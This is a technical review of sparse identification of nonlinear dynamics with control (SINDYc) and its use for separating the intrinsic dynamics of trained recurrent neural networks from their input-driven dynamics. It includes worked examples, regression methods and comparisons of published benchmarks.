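# Sparse equation discovery with inputs for recurrent neural networks

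## What it means to separate a network's own dynamics from its inputs

A recurrent neural network (RNN) is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries its activity from each step to the next. Its activity at each step therefore depends on both the current input and the activity carried over from earlier steps. Neuroscientists train RNNs on the kinds of tasks they give laboratory animals, such as judging which way a cloud of dots drifts or holding an angle in memory, and then analyze the trained networks to form hypotheses about how a brain might do the same tasks.

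Sparse equation discovery is a family of regression methods that search for a short formula describing how a system changes over time. If the formula includes the input as well as the network's activity, a reader could in principle see which changes the network makes by itself and which the input causes. But "by itself" needs a careful definition, and some of the difficulty arises before anyone runs a regression.

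### The update rule and a running total

The vector of unit activities that an RNN carries forward is its hidden state, x. The input, u, is any known external signal fed to the network (control theory calls it a control, whether or not anyone steers with it). One step of the network is then

x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t))

where F stays the same once training has finished. Torre, Viscione and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of RNNs emulating Hidden Markov Models*, used about the plainest version there is: F multiplies the previous state by one weight matrix and the input by another, adds the two results and sets every negative value to zero.

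Many papers write the same thing in continuous time, dx/dt = f(x, u), which gives the rate of change in place of the next value. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024), in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, trained networks of this form (noise left out here):

τ dx/dt = −x + σ(W_rec x + W_in u + b)

Here τ sets the time scale, W_rec holds the weights between units, W_in holds the weights from the input, and b is a constant offset. σ is the softplus function, ln(1 + eᶻ), which is smooth and always positive.

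A simple invented example is a network with one unit that keeps a running total, x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t). If it starts at 0 and receives the inputs 2, −1 and 3, its state becomes 2, 1 and then 4. Without input the state stays constant, so all the change comes from the input. If the unit is slightly leaky, x(t+1) = 0.9x(t) + u(t), the same inputs give 2, 0.8 and 3.72, and after ten further steps without input about 35% of the total is left. This unit has dynamics of its own, a decay towards zero, in addition to the changes caused by the input.

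### The split, and the reference input it depends on

The separation for any network is

F(x, u) = F(x, 0) + [F(x, u) − F(x, 0)]

F(x, 0) is the autonomous dynamics, or what the state would do next if the input were zero. The bracketed term is the change due to the input. For the leaky unit, these terms are 0.9x and u. The equation holds for every F because it only adds and subtracts F(x, 0), so it is a definition rather than a finding about any particular network.

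The bracketed term, which is the input's contribution, usually depends on the state x as well as the input u. Suppose a unit follows x(t+1) = tanh(x + u), where tanh keeps all values between −1 and 1. An input of 1 adds 0.76 to the next value if the state is 0, but only 0.03 if the state is 2, where the unit is nearly saturated. One can still separate the input's contribution from the rest, even though it varies with the state.

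Zero is also a choice. Any other reference value u₀ gives an equally valid split, F(x, u₀) + [F(x, u) − F(x, u₀)], and the choice matters most for cues that stay on throughout a trial. Give the leaky unit a context cue c, equal to 0 or 1:

x(t+1) = 0.9x + 0.1cx + u

Whether this network integrates by itself depends on which value of the cue c is taken as the reference. With c = 0 as the reference, the unit is leaky, and the cue is an input that cancels the leak. With c = 1 as the reference, the unit keeps a perfect total on its own, and removing the cue introduces the leak. Both descriptions make the same numerical predictions.

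Networks trained on tasks often have this ambiguity. Driscoll and colleagues give their networks a 15-entry rule input that marks the current task and stays on for the whole trial. They treat each stretch of constant input as a separate autonomous system, so the rule becomes part of the network's own dynamics. In the context-dependent integration task of *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), static context inputs likewise mark which of two noisy streams the network should add up. If a context input c equals 1 in every recorded trial, the regression columns for cx and x are identical and no method can separate their effects, so the data have to include both contexts.

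Leaving the input out is worse. *BRAID* (2025), which presents a method for modelling brain recordings together with behaviour, repeats a warning from earlier work that the dynamics of an unmodelled input can be mistaken for those of the brain area that receives it. In *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, Versteeg, McCart and colleagues (2025) describe a related failure called "dynamical misattribution", in which a model that is not given the inputs can infer incorrect ones that reproduce the activity perfectly even though its intrinsic dynamics are wrong. These errors are easier to avoid with an artificial network, because the experimenter supplied the input u and has a record of it.

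Studying F(x, 0) alone can also mislead, because a network's computation may exist only when input drives it. Torre and colleagues trained networks to imitate systems that jump at random between a few discrete states, with random noise as the only input. Without the noise, activity from any random starting state collapsed to a single resting state, with no trace of the several states the network had learned to imitate. With the noise on, activity followed closed orbits, with slow stretches that corresponded to the different outputs.

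### Fixed points and attractors

A fixed point for a given input u is a state x that does not change while the input stays at u, so x = F(x, u) in discrete time and f(x, u) = 0 in continuous time. It is stable if nearby states return to it and unstable if they move away. A saddle attracts along some directions and repels along others. An attractor is a state or set of states that nearby states approach, such as a stable fixed point or a loop that the state keeps travelling around (a limit cycle). Line attractors and ring attractors are sets of fixed points, or of states that barely change, arranged along a line or a circle.

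One invented equation is enough to show most of this:

dx/dt = x − x³ + u

With u = 0, the unit has stable fixed points at −1 and 1 and an unstable one at 0. It therefore acts as a switch with two positions. A state that starts at 0.2 ends at 1, and a state that starts at −0.2 ends at −1.

### Three ways an input can act

The simplest input term is additive. In dx/dt = −x + u, the input u adds the same amount to the rate of change whatever the state x is.

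In dx/dt = −x + ux, the input's effect depends on the state. An input of 0.5 halves the rate of decay, an input of 1 stops the decay, and at x = 0 no input has any effect. A state-input product like ux therefore adjusts the network's own dynamics. *Synergistic pathways of modulation enable robust task packing within neural dynamics* (Vedovati and Ching, 2024) compares two ways context can modulate an RNN, by changing the excitability of its units or the strength of its synapses. A synapse multiplies the activity that passes through it, so context acting on synapses enters the equation as a product. Context acting on excitability can enter as a plain offset if it only shifts a unit's threshold.

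Products of state and input also appear in networks whose connections only add the input. Near zero, the softplus is roughly ln 2 + z/2 + z²/8. If z = x + u, where x is the state and u is the input, the squared term contains xu/4. A state-input product in a fitted equation is therefore no evidence that the network has a multiplicative connection.

The third way depends on how long the input lasts, and either kind of term can produce it. An input that stays constant for long enough changes where the fixed points lie. In the switch equation, the fixed points near −1 and 0 vanish once u exceeds about 0.385, and holding u at 0.5 leaves a single fixed point at about 1.19. A short pulse of the same input, acting through the same +u term, pushes the state, and if the state passes 0 before the pulse ends, it then settles at 1.

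In the memory task MemoryPro, a network receives an angle, holds it through a delay, and outputs it once a "fixation" input drops from 1 to 0. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on this task alone and found a ring of fixed points at every fixation value they tried between 1 and 0. Changing this input rotated the ring into directions that the output weights read. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) traces the fixed points of a network trained on 15 tasks and reports a single stable one at fixation 0, which is replaced near fixation 1 by a family of marginal fixed points, which neither attract nor repel along the family. The same input seems to move an existing structure in the first network and to create it in the second.

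Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, found that sensory input to a decision-making network determined the choice through its effect on the position of an unstable fixed point, not through the direction in which it pushed the state.

### What integration and memory tasks require

In an integration task, the network must keep a running total of its input. The input must move the state, and the state must then stay where the input left it, so every possible total needs its own fixed point, which is why researchers expect a line attractor. In practice, an approximation is enough. Trials in the integration task of *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* last 30 steps. Over that time, a unit that leaks 0.1% per step loses only 3% of an early input, while one that leaks 10%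 per step loses 96%.

A network that remembers a few discrete values needs separate stable fixed points. In the three-bit flip-flop task, three channels carry occasional pulses of +1 or −1, and the network must output the sign of the last pulse on each. It must store eight combinations, and Versteeg and colleagues describe the usual solution as a cube with a stable fixed point at each corner. A network that remembers an angle needs a ring of stable fixed points, since the stored value can lie anywhere on a circle.

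These are expectations about what would work, and a trained network may do something else. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) reports that ordinarily trained networks integrated evidence along a line of approximate fixed points in each context. Networks trained with a penalty for resembling that standard solution used oscillations, and their activity no longer ran along slow or fixed points. Because networks trained on the same task can have different dynamics, the dynamics have to be checked in each trained network.

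### Why the weights are not an explanation

Someone who has trained an RNN knows every number in F. For a 256-unit network with 20 inputs, like those of Driscoll and colleagues, that means 65,536 recurrent weights and 5,120 input weights. Each unit's next value depends on all the others through a nonlinear function, and the behaviour of interest appears only after the network has applied F many times. The list of weights doesn't directly show, for example, that the network holds eight memories. Marraffa and colleagues note that a complete understanding is often hard to reach even when all the parameters are known, and Torre and colleagues still call it an open problem.

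The standard approach comes from *Opening the Black Box* (Sussillo and Barak, 2012), which hypothesized that a network's stable and unstable fixed points, together with a linear approximation of the dynamics around each, can reveal crucial aspects of how the network computes. This approach has worked well, and most of what researchers know about task-trained RNNs rests on it. But Marraffa and colleagues point out that the search for "slow points", where the state barely moves, relies on thresholds that the analyst picks, and that the linear approximations hold only close to a fixed point. Driscoll and colleagues say that their own analysis is also limited when inputs keep changing. An equation that covers a whole region of states and includes the input u would help with both the local approximations and the changing inputs.

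### The idea of SINDy

Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics (SINDy) starts from recordings of a system's state and its rate of change. The analyst chooses a library of candidate functions, say 1, x, x² and x³, and a regression looks for a combination that reproduces the rate of change with as few of them as possible. Li, Larrañaga and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Introduction to Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics for Engineering Applications* that the method assumes a few terms govern most physical systems. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz (2016), in *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)*, extended the library to functions of the input and to products of state and input. Given good data from the switch above, the method should return only x, −x³ and u. With a polynomial library, the terms without u are the autonomous dynamics at zero input, and the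 terms with u are the bracket.

### How much published work there is

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted SINDYc to the hidden states of an RNN trained on a task. A thesis or workshop paper may have been overlooked, but there is no established body of results, so any account of what SINDYc would find in such a network is an extrapolation from related work.

The most closely related methods that use trained networks and include the input are linear. *InputDSA* (Huang, Ostrow and colleagues, 2025) fits x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), usually after expanding the state into a larger set of variables, so that the matrix A captures the intrinsic dynamics and B captures how the input enters. When applied to RNNs that had learned from reward, the method showed that high-performing networks had similar dynamics, while poor performers varied more. Tests on simulated systems suggest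 that B is harder to recover than A. When only 2 of 20 state variables were visible, ordinary regression scored 0.19 at grouping systems that shared an input matrix, where 1 is best, because inputs also reached the visible variables through the hidden ones. A version designed for partial observation scored 0.83. Compressing a large network to a few coordinates before fitting is likely to cause some of the same trouble.

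*Analyzing the Dynamics of WSBM-based Echo State Networks using InputDSA* (2026) fits the ordinary linear model to reservoir networks, whose recurrent weights are fixed in advance. The input vector includes the agent's previous action, which presumably depends on the earlier hidden state. This complicates the analysis because Brunton and colleagues showed that regression cannot distinguish internal feedback from an input computed purely from the state, unless an independent disturbance also changes the input.

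The models of Marraffa and colleagues are nonlinear and come from trained task networks, but they are dense, meaning they keep every polynomial term up to a chosen order. Their fourth-order model of an oscillating network, with two coordinates and one input, allows 35 terms in each of its two equations. SINDYc would try to use only a few of those terms.

Sparse fits also exist for other systems. *Uncovering dynamical equations of stochastic decision models using data-driven SINDy algorithm* (2024) applies SINDy to simulated cognitive models of decision-making, not to a trained network. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics and Koopman operators with Shallow Recurrent Decoder Networks* (2025) builds SINDy into a recurrent network to model physical data. The closest in form may be *Discovering Latent Response Laws in Forced Physical Systems* (2026), which learns a small set of coordinates,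 fits them with a sparse equation that includes the input, and checks the equation by running it forward under the recorded input. Its data come from forced physical systems, and nobody seems to have tried the same procedure on the hidden states of a task network.

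## How sparse regression with inputs works: the predator-prey and Lorenz tests

The evidence for SINDYc comes mostly from simulated systems with known equations, where one can compare the fitted equations with the true ones term by term. The two systems that recur throughout the literature are a pair of equations for predator and prey populations and the Lorenz equations, a chaotic three-variable model of convection. The procedure is the same for any system, and several of its steps involve choices that affect how much of the system's change is attributed to the input.

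### From recordings to a regression

The analyst records the state x and the input u at m moments and stacks them into two tables, X and U, with one row per moment. For a system in continuous time, the analyst also needs a table of rates of change, Ẋ. These rates can rarely be measured directly, so the analyst usually estimates them from differences between neighbouring samples.

Differencing amplifies noise. Li and colleagues give the example of a noise component A sin(ωt), whose derivative has amplitude Aω. A ripple of amplitude 0.01 at ω = 100 therefore adds an error of amplitude 1 to the rate of change. To limit this error, Brunton and colleagues use total variation regularization to estimate a derivative that fits the data without many small wiggles.

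Sparse regression on an RNN that updates in discrete steps doesn't need a derivative. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics for model predictive control* (Kaiser, Kutz and Brunton, 2018) replaces Ẋ with X′, the same states shifted one step ahead, and fits x(t+1) = F(x(t), u(t)) directly. *Sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics with library optimization mechanism* (2025) uses the same form and counts both disturbances and deliberate controls as inputs.

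In this form, the size of the coefficients depends on the step length. If a network follows the switch equation dx/dt = x − x³ + u in steps of 0.01, its update is x(t+1) = 1.01x − 0.01x³ + 0.01u, and a rule that deletes coefficients below 0.1 would keep only the first term. Fitting (X′ − X)/0.01 avoids this because the coefficients are then 1, −1 and 1, as in the original equation.

### The library and its size

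The candidate library is a wide table with one column for each function that the equation may contain:

Θ(X, U) = [1  X  U  X⊗X  X⊗U  U⊗U  …]

X⊗U stands for every product of a state variable with an input, evaluated at each recorded moment. The regression then looks for a table of coefficients Ξ such that

Ẋ ≈ Θ(X, U) Ξ

Each column of Ξ holds the coefficients of one state variable's equation. The library functions may be strongly nonlinear, but the equations are linear in the coefficients, so linear regression can estimate them.

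With n state variables, q inputs and all products up to degree d, the library has

C(n + q + d, d) = (n + q + d)! / [(n + q)! d!]

functions, including the constant. For three state variables, one input and degree 3, this gives C(7, 3) = 35, of which 20 contain only the state and 15 contain the input. Three equations with 35 candidates each have 105 coefficients, and the Lorenz equations with an input added to the first variable use 8 of them. Ten state variables would need 364 functions per equation. A network with 256 units and 20 inputs would need 38,503 even at degree 2, so analysts have to compress a large network first.

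Kaiser and colleagues recommend starting with polynomials and adding other functions, such as sines, if needed. One of their test systems is a simplified model of the F-8 fighter aircraft. The equation for the rate of change of its pitch rate contains varied input terms, roughly −21u + 6.3x₁²u + 46x₁u² + 61u³, where u is the tail deflection and x₁ is the angle of attack. A library without state-input products could not represent this equation.

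### Solving for few terms

Ordinary least squares would give almost every column a nonzero coefficient, because even an irrelevant column helps a little to fit noise. One remedy is LASSO, a form of regression that charges for the size of the coefficients. For state variable k, it solves

ξ_k = argmin over ξ of ½‖ẋ_k − Θ(X, U) ξ‖² + λ‖ξ‖₁

where ẋ_k is that variable's column of rates and ‖ξ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. Raising λ sets more coefficients to exactly zero, but it also shrinks the ones that remain.

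Sequentially thresholded least squares avoids the shrinkage. It fits all the columns by ordinary least squares, sets every coefficient smaller than a threshold ε to zero, and fits the remaining columns again, until no more coefficients drop out. Suppose, as an invented example, that the first fit to slightly noisy data from the switch is

dx/dt = 0.94x − 0.95x³ + 1.03u + 0.06x² − 0.04xu

A threshold of 0.1 removes the last two terms. The second fit uses only the remaining three columns and would normally bring their coefficients closer to 1, −1 and 1.

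The size of a coefficient depends on the units. Recording u in thousandths of the original unit makes its numbers 1,000 times larger and reduces its coefficient from 1 to 0.001. The same threshold would then delete the input from the equation, although the system has not changed. Li and colleagues recommend normalizing the columns when their magnitudes differ greatly. For the aircraft, Kaiser and colleagues used a λ of 0.0001 for the angle of attack, whose equation has a coefficient as small as 0.019, and 0.01 for the other two variables.

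Neither algorithm is certain to find the right terms. Kaiser and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions guaranteeing a unique LASSO solution may not hold in practice, and that false terms can appear. Errors usually come from columns that resemble each other. For states spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, x² and x³ have a correlation of 0.986, so exchanging one for the other barely changes the fit. *System identification based on characteristic curves* (2024) argues that several models will unavoidably fit the same data unless the library functions are orthogonal, which roughly means uncorrelated over the recorded data.

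### Choosing the threshold

The threshold λ must be high enough to remove spurious terms without deleting real ones. Brunton and colleagues first sweep λ coarsely to find where terms begin to disappear and where the error begins to rise, then search that range more finely. They look for the model at the elbow of the curve of error against number of terms, beyond which extra terms bring little improvement. But the curve may have no sharp elbow, or several models may cluster near the elbow, as Mangan, Kutz and colleagues (2017) point out in *Model selection for dynamical systems via sparse regression and information criteria*.

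An exhaustive search is no alternative. Each of 35 candidate functions can be in or out, which allows about 34 billion versions of a single equation, and Mangan and colleagues put the number at about 10³⁸ for five state variables and degree 4. They therefore use the threshold sweep to produce a short list and then score each model on it with the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = m ln(RSS/m) + 2k

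Here k is the number of terms, m is the number of observations and RSS is the sum of squared errors. A lower score is better. They count a whole time series as one observation and compute its error with a rollout, running the fitted equation forward from the starting state on its own predictions. With 100 validation series, an extra term improves the score only if it reduces the RSS by more than about 2%.

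Mangan and colleagues follow the rule of thumb that a model within 2 points of the best has strong support and one 10 or more points behind has none. On the Lorenz equations, the true model had strong support, and a version with one small extra term had weak support. These tests had no external input, but the scoring works the same way with one, as long as the rollout receives the recorded u.

In *WSINDy for Model Predictive Control with Applications to Fusion, Drones, and Chaos*, López, Partridge and colleagues (2026) choose the threshold automatically. They try 100 thresholds between 0.0001 and 1. For each one, they add the relative change in the fitted values compared with the full least-squares fit to the fraction of the library that remains, and they use the threshold with the lowest sum. In a library of 35 functions, each term adds 1/35 to the sum, so dropping a term lowers the sum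 if it changes the fitted values by less than about 3%. This is a sensible way to remove unneeded terms, but it could also remove a weak input, or a strong one that acts only in a few brief pulses.

### What the 2016 tests found

Brunton and colleagues first tested SINDYc on predator and prey populations with an input that adds prey:

dx₁/dt = ax₁ − bx₁x₂ + u²

dx₂/dt = −cx₂ + dx₁x₂

The prey population x₁ grows on its own and shrinks when it meets the predators x₂, and the predators starve without prey. The input u(t) = 2 sin(t) + 2 sin(t/10) enters the equations as u², so the method had to select the column u² and leave out u.

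They fitted the equations to the first 100 time units and predicted the next 100. Plain SINDy, without the input, produced an unstable model. Its library contained only functions of the two populations, so those functions had to account for an inflow averaging about 4 units of prey per unit of time. SINDYc found the correct terms, with coefficients accurate to machine precision, the limit set by the computer's rounding. However, the data had no measurement noise, and the forcing signal from the training period continued through the test period.

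The second system was the Lorenz equations, with some function g of the input added to the first:

dx/dt = σ(y − x) + g(u)

dy/dt = x(ρ − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − βz

with σ = 10, ρ = 28 and β = 8/3. When an external signal drove the system, SINDYc again identified the equations and the input terms correctly. Brunton and colleagues then made the problem harder by computing the input from the current state, as a feedback controller would, and adding white noise, a random signal with no pattern over time. They trained on 20 time units of these data. For the next 20 they switched the input to u(t) = 50 sin(10t), which the training data did not contain. Plain SINDy missed the effect of the input, while SINDYc identified the model and predicted the response to the new signal.

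The Lorenz result is better evidence than the predator-prey result that the method correctly separated the feedback from the system's internal dynamics. A model that had confused the two could still have predicted well while the feedback continued, but it would have gone wrong once the feedback stopped. Both tests favoured the method, however, because every state variable was visible and the library contained the true terms. An experimenter can also record every unit of a trained RNN, but the library usually won't contain the true terms, because functions such as tanh and softplus are not finite polynomials. A polynomial equation can only approximate them over the range of states in the data.

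Kaiser and colleagues later tested similar systems with noise, and with different input signals for training and testing. For the predator-prey equations, they added noise with a standard deviation between 1% and 50% of the variation in the states. All the models predicted less accurately as the noise grew, but SINDYc was generally more accurate than a linear model and a neural network with ten hidden units.

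### When the input depends on the state

Brunton and colleagues added noise to the feedback because the regression has no unique answer without it. A small constructed case shows why. Suppose the true system is

dx/dt = −x + u

and a controller sets u = −2x. Every recording then satisfies dx/dt = −3x. If the regression fits dx/dt = ax + bu, it will find a perfect fit for any a and b such that a − 2b = −3. The true pair, a = −1 and b = 1, is only one of infinitely many.

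Looking for a sparse equation makes the problem worse here, because the true equation has two terms, while two wrong ones, dx/dt = −3x and dx/dt = 1.5u, have only one each. With a small λ, LASSO would return roughly the second, since it minimizes |a| + |b|. Thresholded least squares starts from the solution with the smallest sum of squares, a = −0.6 and b = 1.2, and a threshold of 0.1 would keep both terms. All of these equations predict perfectly while the controller runs. If someone switches it off and sets u to 0, the real system decays at rate 1, but dx/dt = −3x predicts decay at rate 3, the LASSO equation predicts no change, and the thresholded least-squares equation predicts decay at rate 0.6.

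Even when u only approximately matches a function of the state, the regression is ill-conditioned, meaning that small errors in the data cause large errors in the coefficients. Adding a disturbance d that does not depend on the state fixes this. With u = −2x + d, the data satisfy dx/dt = −3x + d, and the fitted equation becomes dx/dt = (a − 2b)x + bd. Matching coefficients gives b = 1 and a = −1. The disturbance must be large enough relative to the noise, because halving the size of d doubles the uncertainty in b. Brunton and colleagues suggest either sufficiently large white noise or an occasional kick, such as a large impulse or step in u.

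They also suggest fitting the input as a function of the state, U ≈ Θ(X) Ξ_u, which recovers the feedback law. This fit can also reveal a problem. If functions of the state predict u almost perfectly, the main regression has very little information to separate the effect of u from the effects of those functions.

A method can score well on prediction without solving this problem. Javadi, Kargarian and Naraghi-Pour (2025), in *Automatic Regression for Governing Equations with Control (ARGOSc)*, simulated the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard model of self-sustaining oscillation, with the feedback u = −x₁ − x₂. Its second equation is

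dx₂/dt = 1.2(1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁ + u

which under this feedback becomes 0.2x₂ − 1.2x₁²x₂ − 2x₁, with no sign of how much of each coefficient came from u. Their new method explained at least 98.9% of the variance in the test data. They nevertheless report that both it and SINDYc struggled to distinguish the oscillator's own dynamics from the feedback.

### Inputs that vary independently

Even without a controller, the input has to vary in ways that the state does not already predict. *Data-based stochastic model reduction for the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation* (2015) notes that NARMAX, an older family of models with external inputs, also assumes that the input is independent of the output. In most tasks for RNNs, the experimenter generates the input before the trial begins, so the network cannot influence it. The network does influence its input, however, when its choices determine its next observation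 or reward.

An input that the experimenter fixed in advance can still be too similar to the state, because the state depends on earlier inputs. Take dx/dt = −x + u again, now with u = sin(ωt). Once the starting state no longer matters, x is a delayed copy of u, and the correlation between them is 1/√(1 + ω²). At ω = 1 this is 0.71. At ω = 0.1 the input changes slowly enough that the state almost matches it, and the correlation is 0.995. Other things being equal, this correlation makes the standard errors of the two coefficients about 10 times as large as they would be with uncorrelated columns. At ω = 1 they are 1.4 times as large.

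Another problem with a single sine wave as input is that the point (x, u) repeatedly traces an ellipse, whose equation relates x², xu, u² and a constant. If the library contains all four terms, the regression has infinitely many solutions, even for data without noise, so it cannot determine whether the system has a state-input product. An input that takes only a few values causes a similar problem. For example, if u is always 0 or 1, u² equals u.

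Experimenters therefore use more varied signals. For the predator-prey and Lorenz systems, Kaiser and colleagues trained on a Schroeder sweep, a sum of many sine waves with shifted phases. For a model of HIV treatment, they held the dose at random values, each for a random time between 5 hours and 10 days, which gives the system both sudden changes and long periods to settle. *SINDy with Control* (Fasel, Kaiser and colleagues, 2021) used a pseudo-random binary signal, which jumps between two values in a pattern that looks like noise.

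Sometimes the feedback has to stay on during data collection. López and colleagues needed data from a simulated drone while a controller kept it on course, so they made the controller follow a path composed of several frequencies. The commands depended on both the drone's state and a moving target, which supplied some variation independent of the state. The amount depends on the controller, because a drone that follows its target closely has a state that nearly matches the target.

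Brunton and colleagues also propose perturbing a system away from its usual states, because a nonlinear system may look almost linear when recorded only in those states. An RNN is unusually easy to perturb, since the experimenter can feed it any input and start it from any hidden state.

### Older relatives: NARMAX and DMD with control

SINDYc was not the first method to select terms from a list that included external inputs. NARMAX models (nonlinear autoregressive moving average models with exogenous inputs) date from 1981, according to *Meta-Model Structure Selection* (2021). Without the part that models the noise, the form is

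y(k) = F[y(k−1), …, y(k−n_y), u(k−1), …, u(k−n_u)] + e(k)

where y is a measured output, u is the input and e is the error. F is most often a polynomial. *Orthogonal Floating Search Algorithms* (2019) gives a recursive formula for the number of candidate terms, and it leads to the same total as the library count above, with past values in place of state variables. Three past outputs and one past input at degree 3 again give 35.

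The traditional way to choose among them is forward regression with orthogonal least squares, which starts with an empty equation and adds one term at a time. At each step, it removes the part of every remaining candidate that the chosen terms already account for, then picks the candidate that explains the most remaining variance. Thresholded least squares instead starts with the full library and deletes terms. As *NonSysId* (2024) explains, the forward method can be sensitive to the first term it selects, since every later choice builds on it.

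*Data-driven discovery of dynamical models in biology* (2025) distinguishes NARMAX, which aims at prediction and control, from SINDy, which aims at short, interpretable equations. The difference seems to be one of emphasis, since *NonSysId* also treats a parsimonious equation as a goal. For RNNs, the choice of variables matters more. NARMAX uses past values of an output, which is useful when the state is hidden, while SINDYc uses the state itself, which is available in an artificial network, and this makes it easier to look for fixed points.

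Dynamic mode decomposition with control (DMDc) uses least squares to fit the same linear equation as InputDSA, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). It is a special case of discrete-time SINDYc in which the library contains only x and u and the penalty on coefficients is zero.

In a linear model, an input of a given size always has the same effect. Fasel and colleagues simulated an epidemic in which this assumption is badly wrong. The input u is the transmission rate, and new infections occur at the rate uSI, where S is the susceptible share of the population and I is the infectious share, so changing u has no effect when nobody is infectious. They trained a linear model and a SINDYc model on 100 days of data, using exact derivatives and a cubic library for SINDYc. The SINDYc model predicted the epidemic essentially perfectly, while the linear model was unstable and diverged after 150 days.

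Much of this literature judges a model by how well a controller can use it, but a controller can work well with an inaccurate model. In the Lorenz tests of Kaiser and colleagues, a controller with the linear model held the system at a chosen fixed point even though the model's predictions were poor. The controller measures the state again at every step, so it can correct for the model's mistakes. Kaiser and colleagues also report nearly optimal control with a SINDYc model trained on eight noisy measurements, after choosing the most predictive model from 50 repetitions with different noise. Neither result is strong evidence that the model has the right equation.

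### Weak-form, ensemble and ARGOSc variants

Later versions of the method mainly address noise. They matter less for RNNs than for laboratory recordings, because an RNN's hidden states contain no measurement noise except any randomness the experimenter adds. Compressing a network to a few variables leaves errors, but these depend on the state and the input, unlike the random Gaussian noise added in the tests below.

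The weak form gets rid of the derivative. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth test function φ(t) that is zero outside a short window, and then integrates over time. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the noisy data to φ, whose derivative one can calculate exactly:

−∫ φ̇(t) x(t) dt = ∫ φ(t) Θ(x(t), u(t)) ξ dt

Sliding the window along the recording gives one such equation for each position, and sparse regression proceeds as before. The integrals average over many samples, which removes much of the fast noise. But each window needs a run of consecutive samples, so López and colleagues caution that the method may need more data than ordinary SINDYc, particularly when the recordings are very short.

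Ensemble methods repeat the fit on many random resamplings of the data, and sometimes on random subsets of the library as well. López and colleagues first ran 100 fits, each with 90% of the library, and kept the terms that appeared in at least 40% of them. They then ran another 100 fits on resampled data and used the median of each coefficient as its final value, with a stricter cut-off of 60%. This procedure gives a steadier estimate and shows how often each term appears, which would help in judging a doubtful input term.

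López and colleagues compared these variants with noise added to both the training data and the states the controller received. On the Lorenz system, they repeated the test with 200 random draws of noise at 1%, 10% and 25% of each variable's standard deviation. The weak form predicted accurately for longer than SINDYc, with or without an ensemble. In the drone test, the drone often hit a spherical obstacle under ordinary and ensemble SINDYc once the noise reached 20%, while both weak-form versions kept it farther away throughout the tested range. Adding an ensemble to the weak form helped only in some tests and took longer to compute.

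ARGOSc, the method of Javadi and colleagues, still uses the derivative but first smooths the data by fitting short polynomials to neighbouring samples. It then selects terms with an adaptive LASSO, which penalizes some coefficients more than others, and refits the selected terms by ordinary least squares. It repeats the procedure on 2,000 resamplings of the data and keeps a term only if the 95% confidence interval for its coefficient excludes zero. Javadi and colleagues trained ARGOSc and SINDYc on 10 seconds (10,000 samples) of simulated data and tested them on the following 20 seconds. The table gives the R² for the first variable of each system, where 1 is a perfect prediction and anything below 0 is worse than always predicting the average. The noise percentages are amplitudes relative to the signal, converted from the paper's decibel values.

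| System | Noise | SINDYc | ARGOSc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, feedback | 6% | 0.983 | 0.99 |
| Van der Pol, feedback | 20% | 0.947 | 0.998 |
| Predator-prey, sine input | 6% | −0.188 | 0.996 |
| Predator-prey, sine input | 20% | −0.178 | 0.985 |
| Lorenz, cubed-cosine input | 0.4% | −0.523 | 0.999 |
| Lorenz, cubed-cosine input | 1.4% | −0.422 | 0.999 |

ARGOSc scores higher in every row, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret. SINDYc did no better on the predator-prey and Lorenz systems when the noise was lower, which suggests that something else, perhaps the threshold or the method of estimating derivatives, caused much of its failure. A low R² also does not show that an equation has the wrong terms. In the predator-prey test, SINDYc accurately followed nearly two cycles before it drifted, which could happen if its equation had the right terms but slightly wrong coefficients.

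The Lorenz scores for ARGOSc are also surprising, because small errors in that system grow by a factor of roughly 65 million over 20 seconds. A forecast that ran freely for the whole test and still scored 0.999 would need coefficients far more accurate than noisy data normally allow. López and colleagues did not test ARGOSc, so their results do not show whether it or the weak form handles noise better.

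## From one unit worked by hand to a network of hundreds

A single unit is enough to show what a polynomial approximation of a tanh network looks like and where it fails. Take this invented unit, which decays at rate 1 and receives its own activity back through the tanh, together with half of the input:

dx/dt = −x + tanh(x + 0.5u)

### A unit that almost integrates

For small z, tanh z ≈ z − z³/3. Here z = x + 0.5u, and its cube is

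z³ = x³ + 1.5x²u + 0.75xu² + 0.125u³

Dividing the cube by 3 and substituting gives

dx/dt ≈ 0.5u − 0.333x³ − 0.5x²u − 0.25xu² − 0.042u³

The equation has no linear term in x because the feedback +x cancels the decay −x. The only term without the input is −0.333x³, which is tiny near zero. Starting from 0.1, the unit loses about 3% of its value in ten time units without input, whereas plain decay, dx/dt = −x, would remove more than 99.99%. An input of 0.2 held for one time unit moves the state from 0 to about 0.1. So near zero, the unit holds its value until an input changes it, as integration requires. It holds large values less well. Without input, 0.5 falls to 0.31 over ten time units.

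The product terms show how the input's effect changes with the state. Because of −0.5x²u, an input moves the state less when the state is far from zero, where the tanh is flatter. The term −0.25xu² pulls the state towards zero whatever the input's sign. If the input is noise with mean 0 and variance 1, this term produces a leak at a rate of roughly 0.25. The unit hardly leaks when the input is off, so an analyst who looked only at the autonomous dynamics would miss this leak.

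The expansion is accurate only while x + 0.5u is small. At x = 1, the terms 0.5u and −0.5x²u cancel, so a small input has almost no effect in the expansion, but its effect in the exact equation is 0.21u. Beyond x = 1, the expansion gives the effect of a small input the wrong sign.

A regression does not return these coefficients anyway, because it looks for the best fit over the whole recorded range. With u = 0 and states spread evenly between −2 and 2, the best fit with x and x³ is about

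dx/dt = −0.13x − 0.11x³

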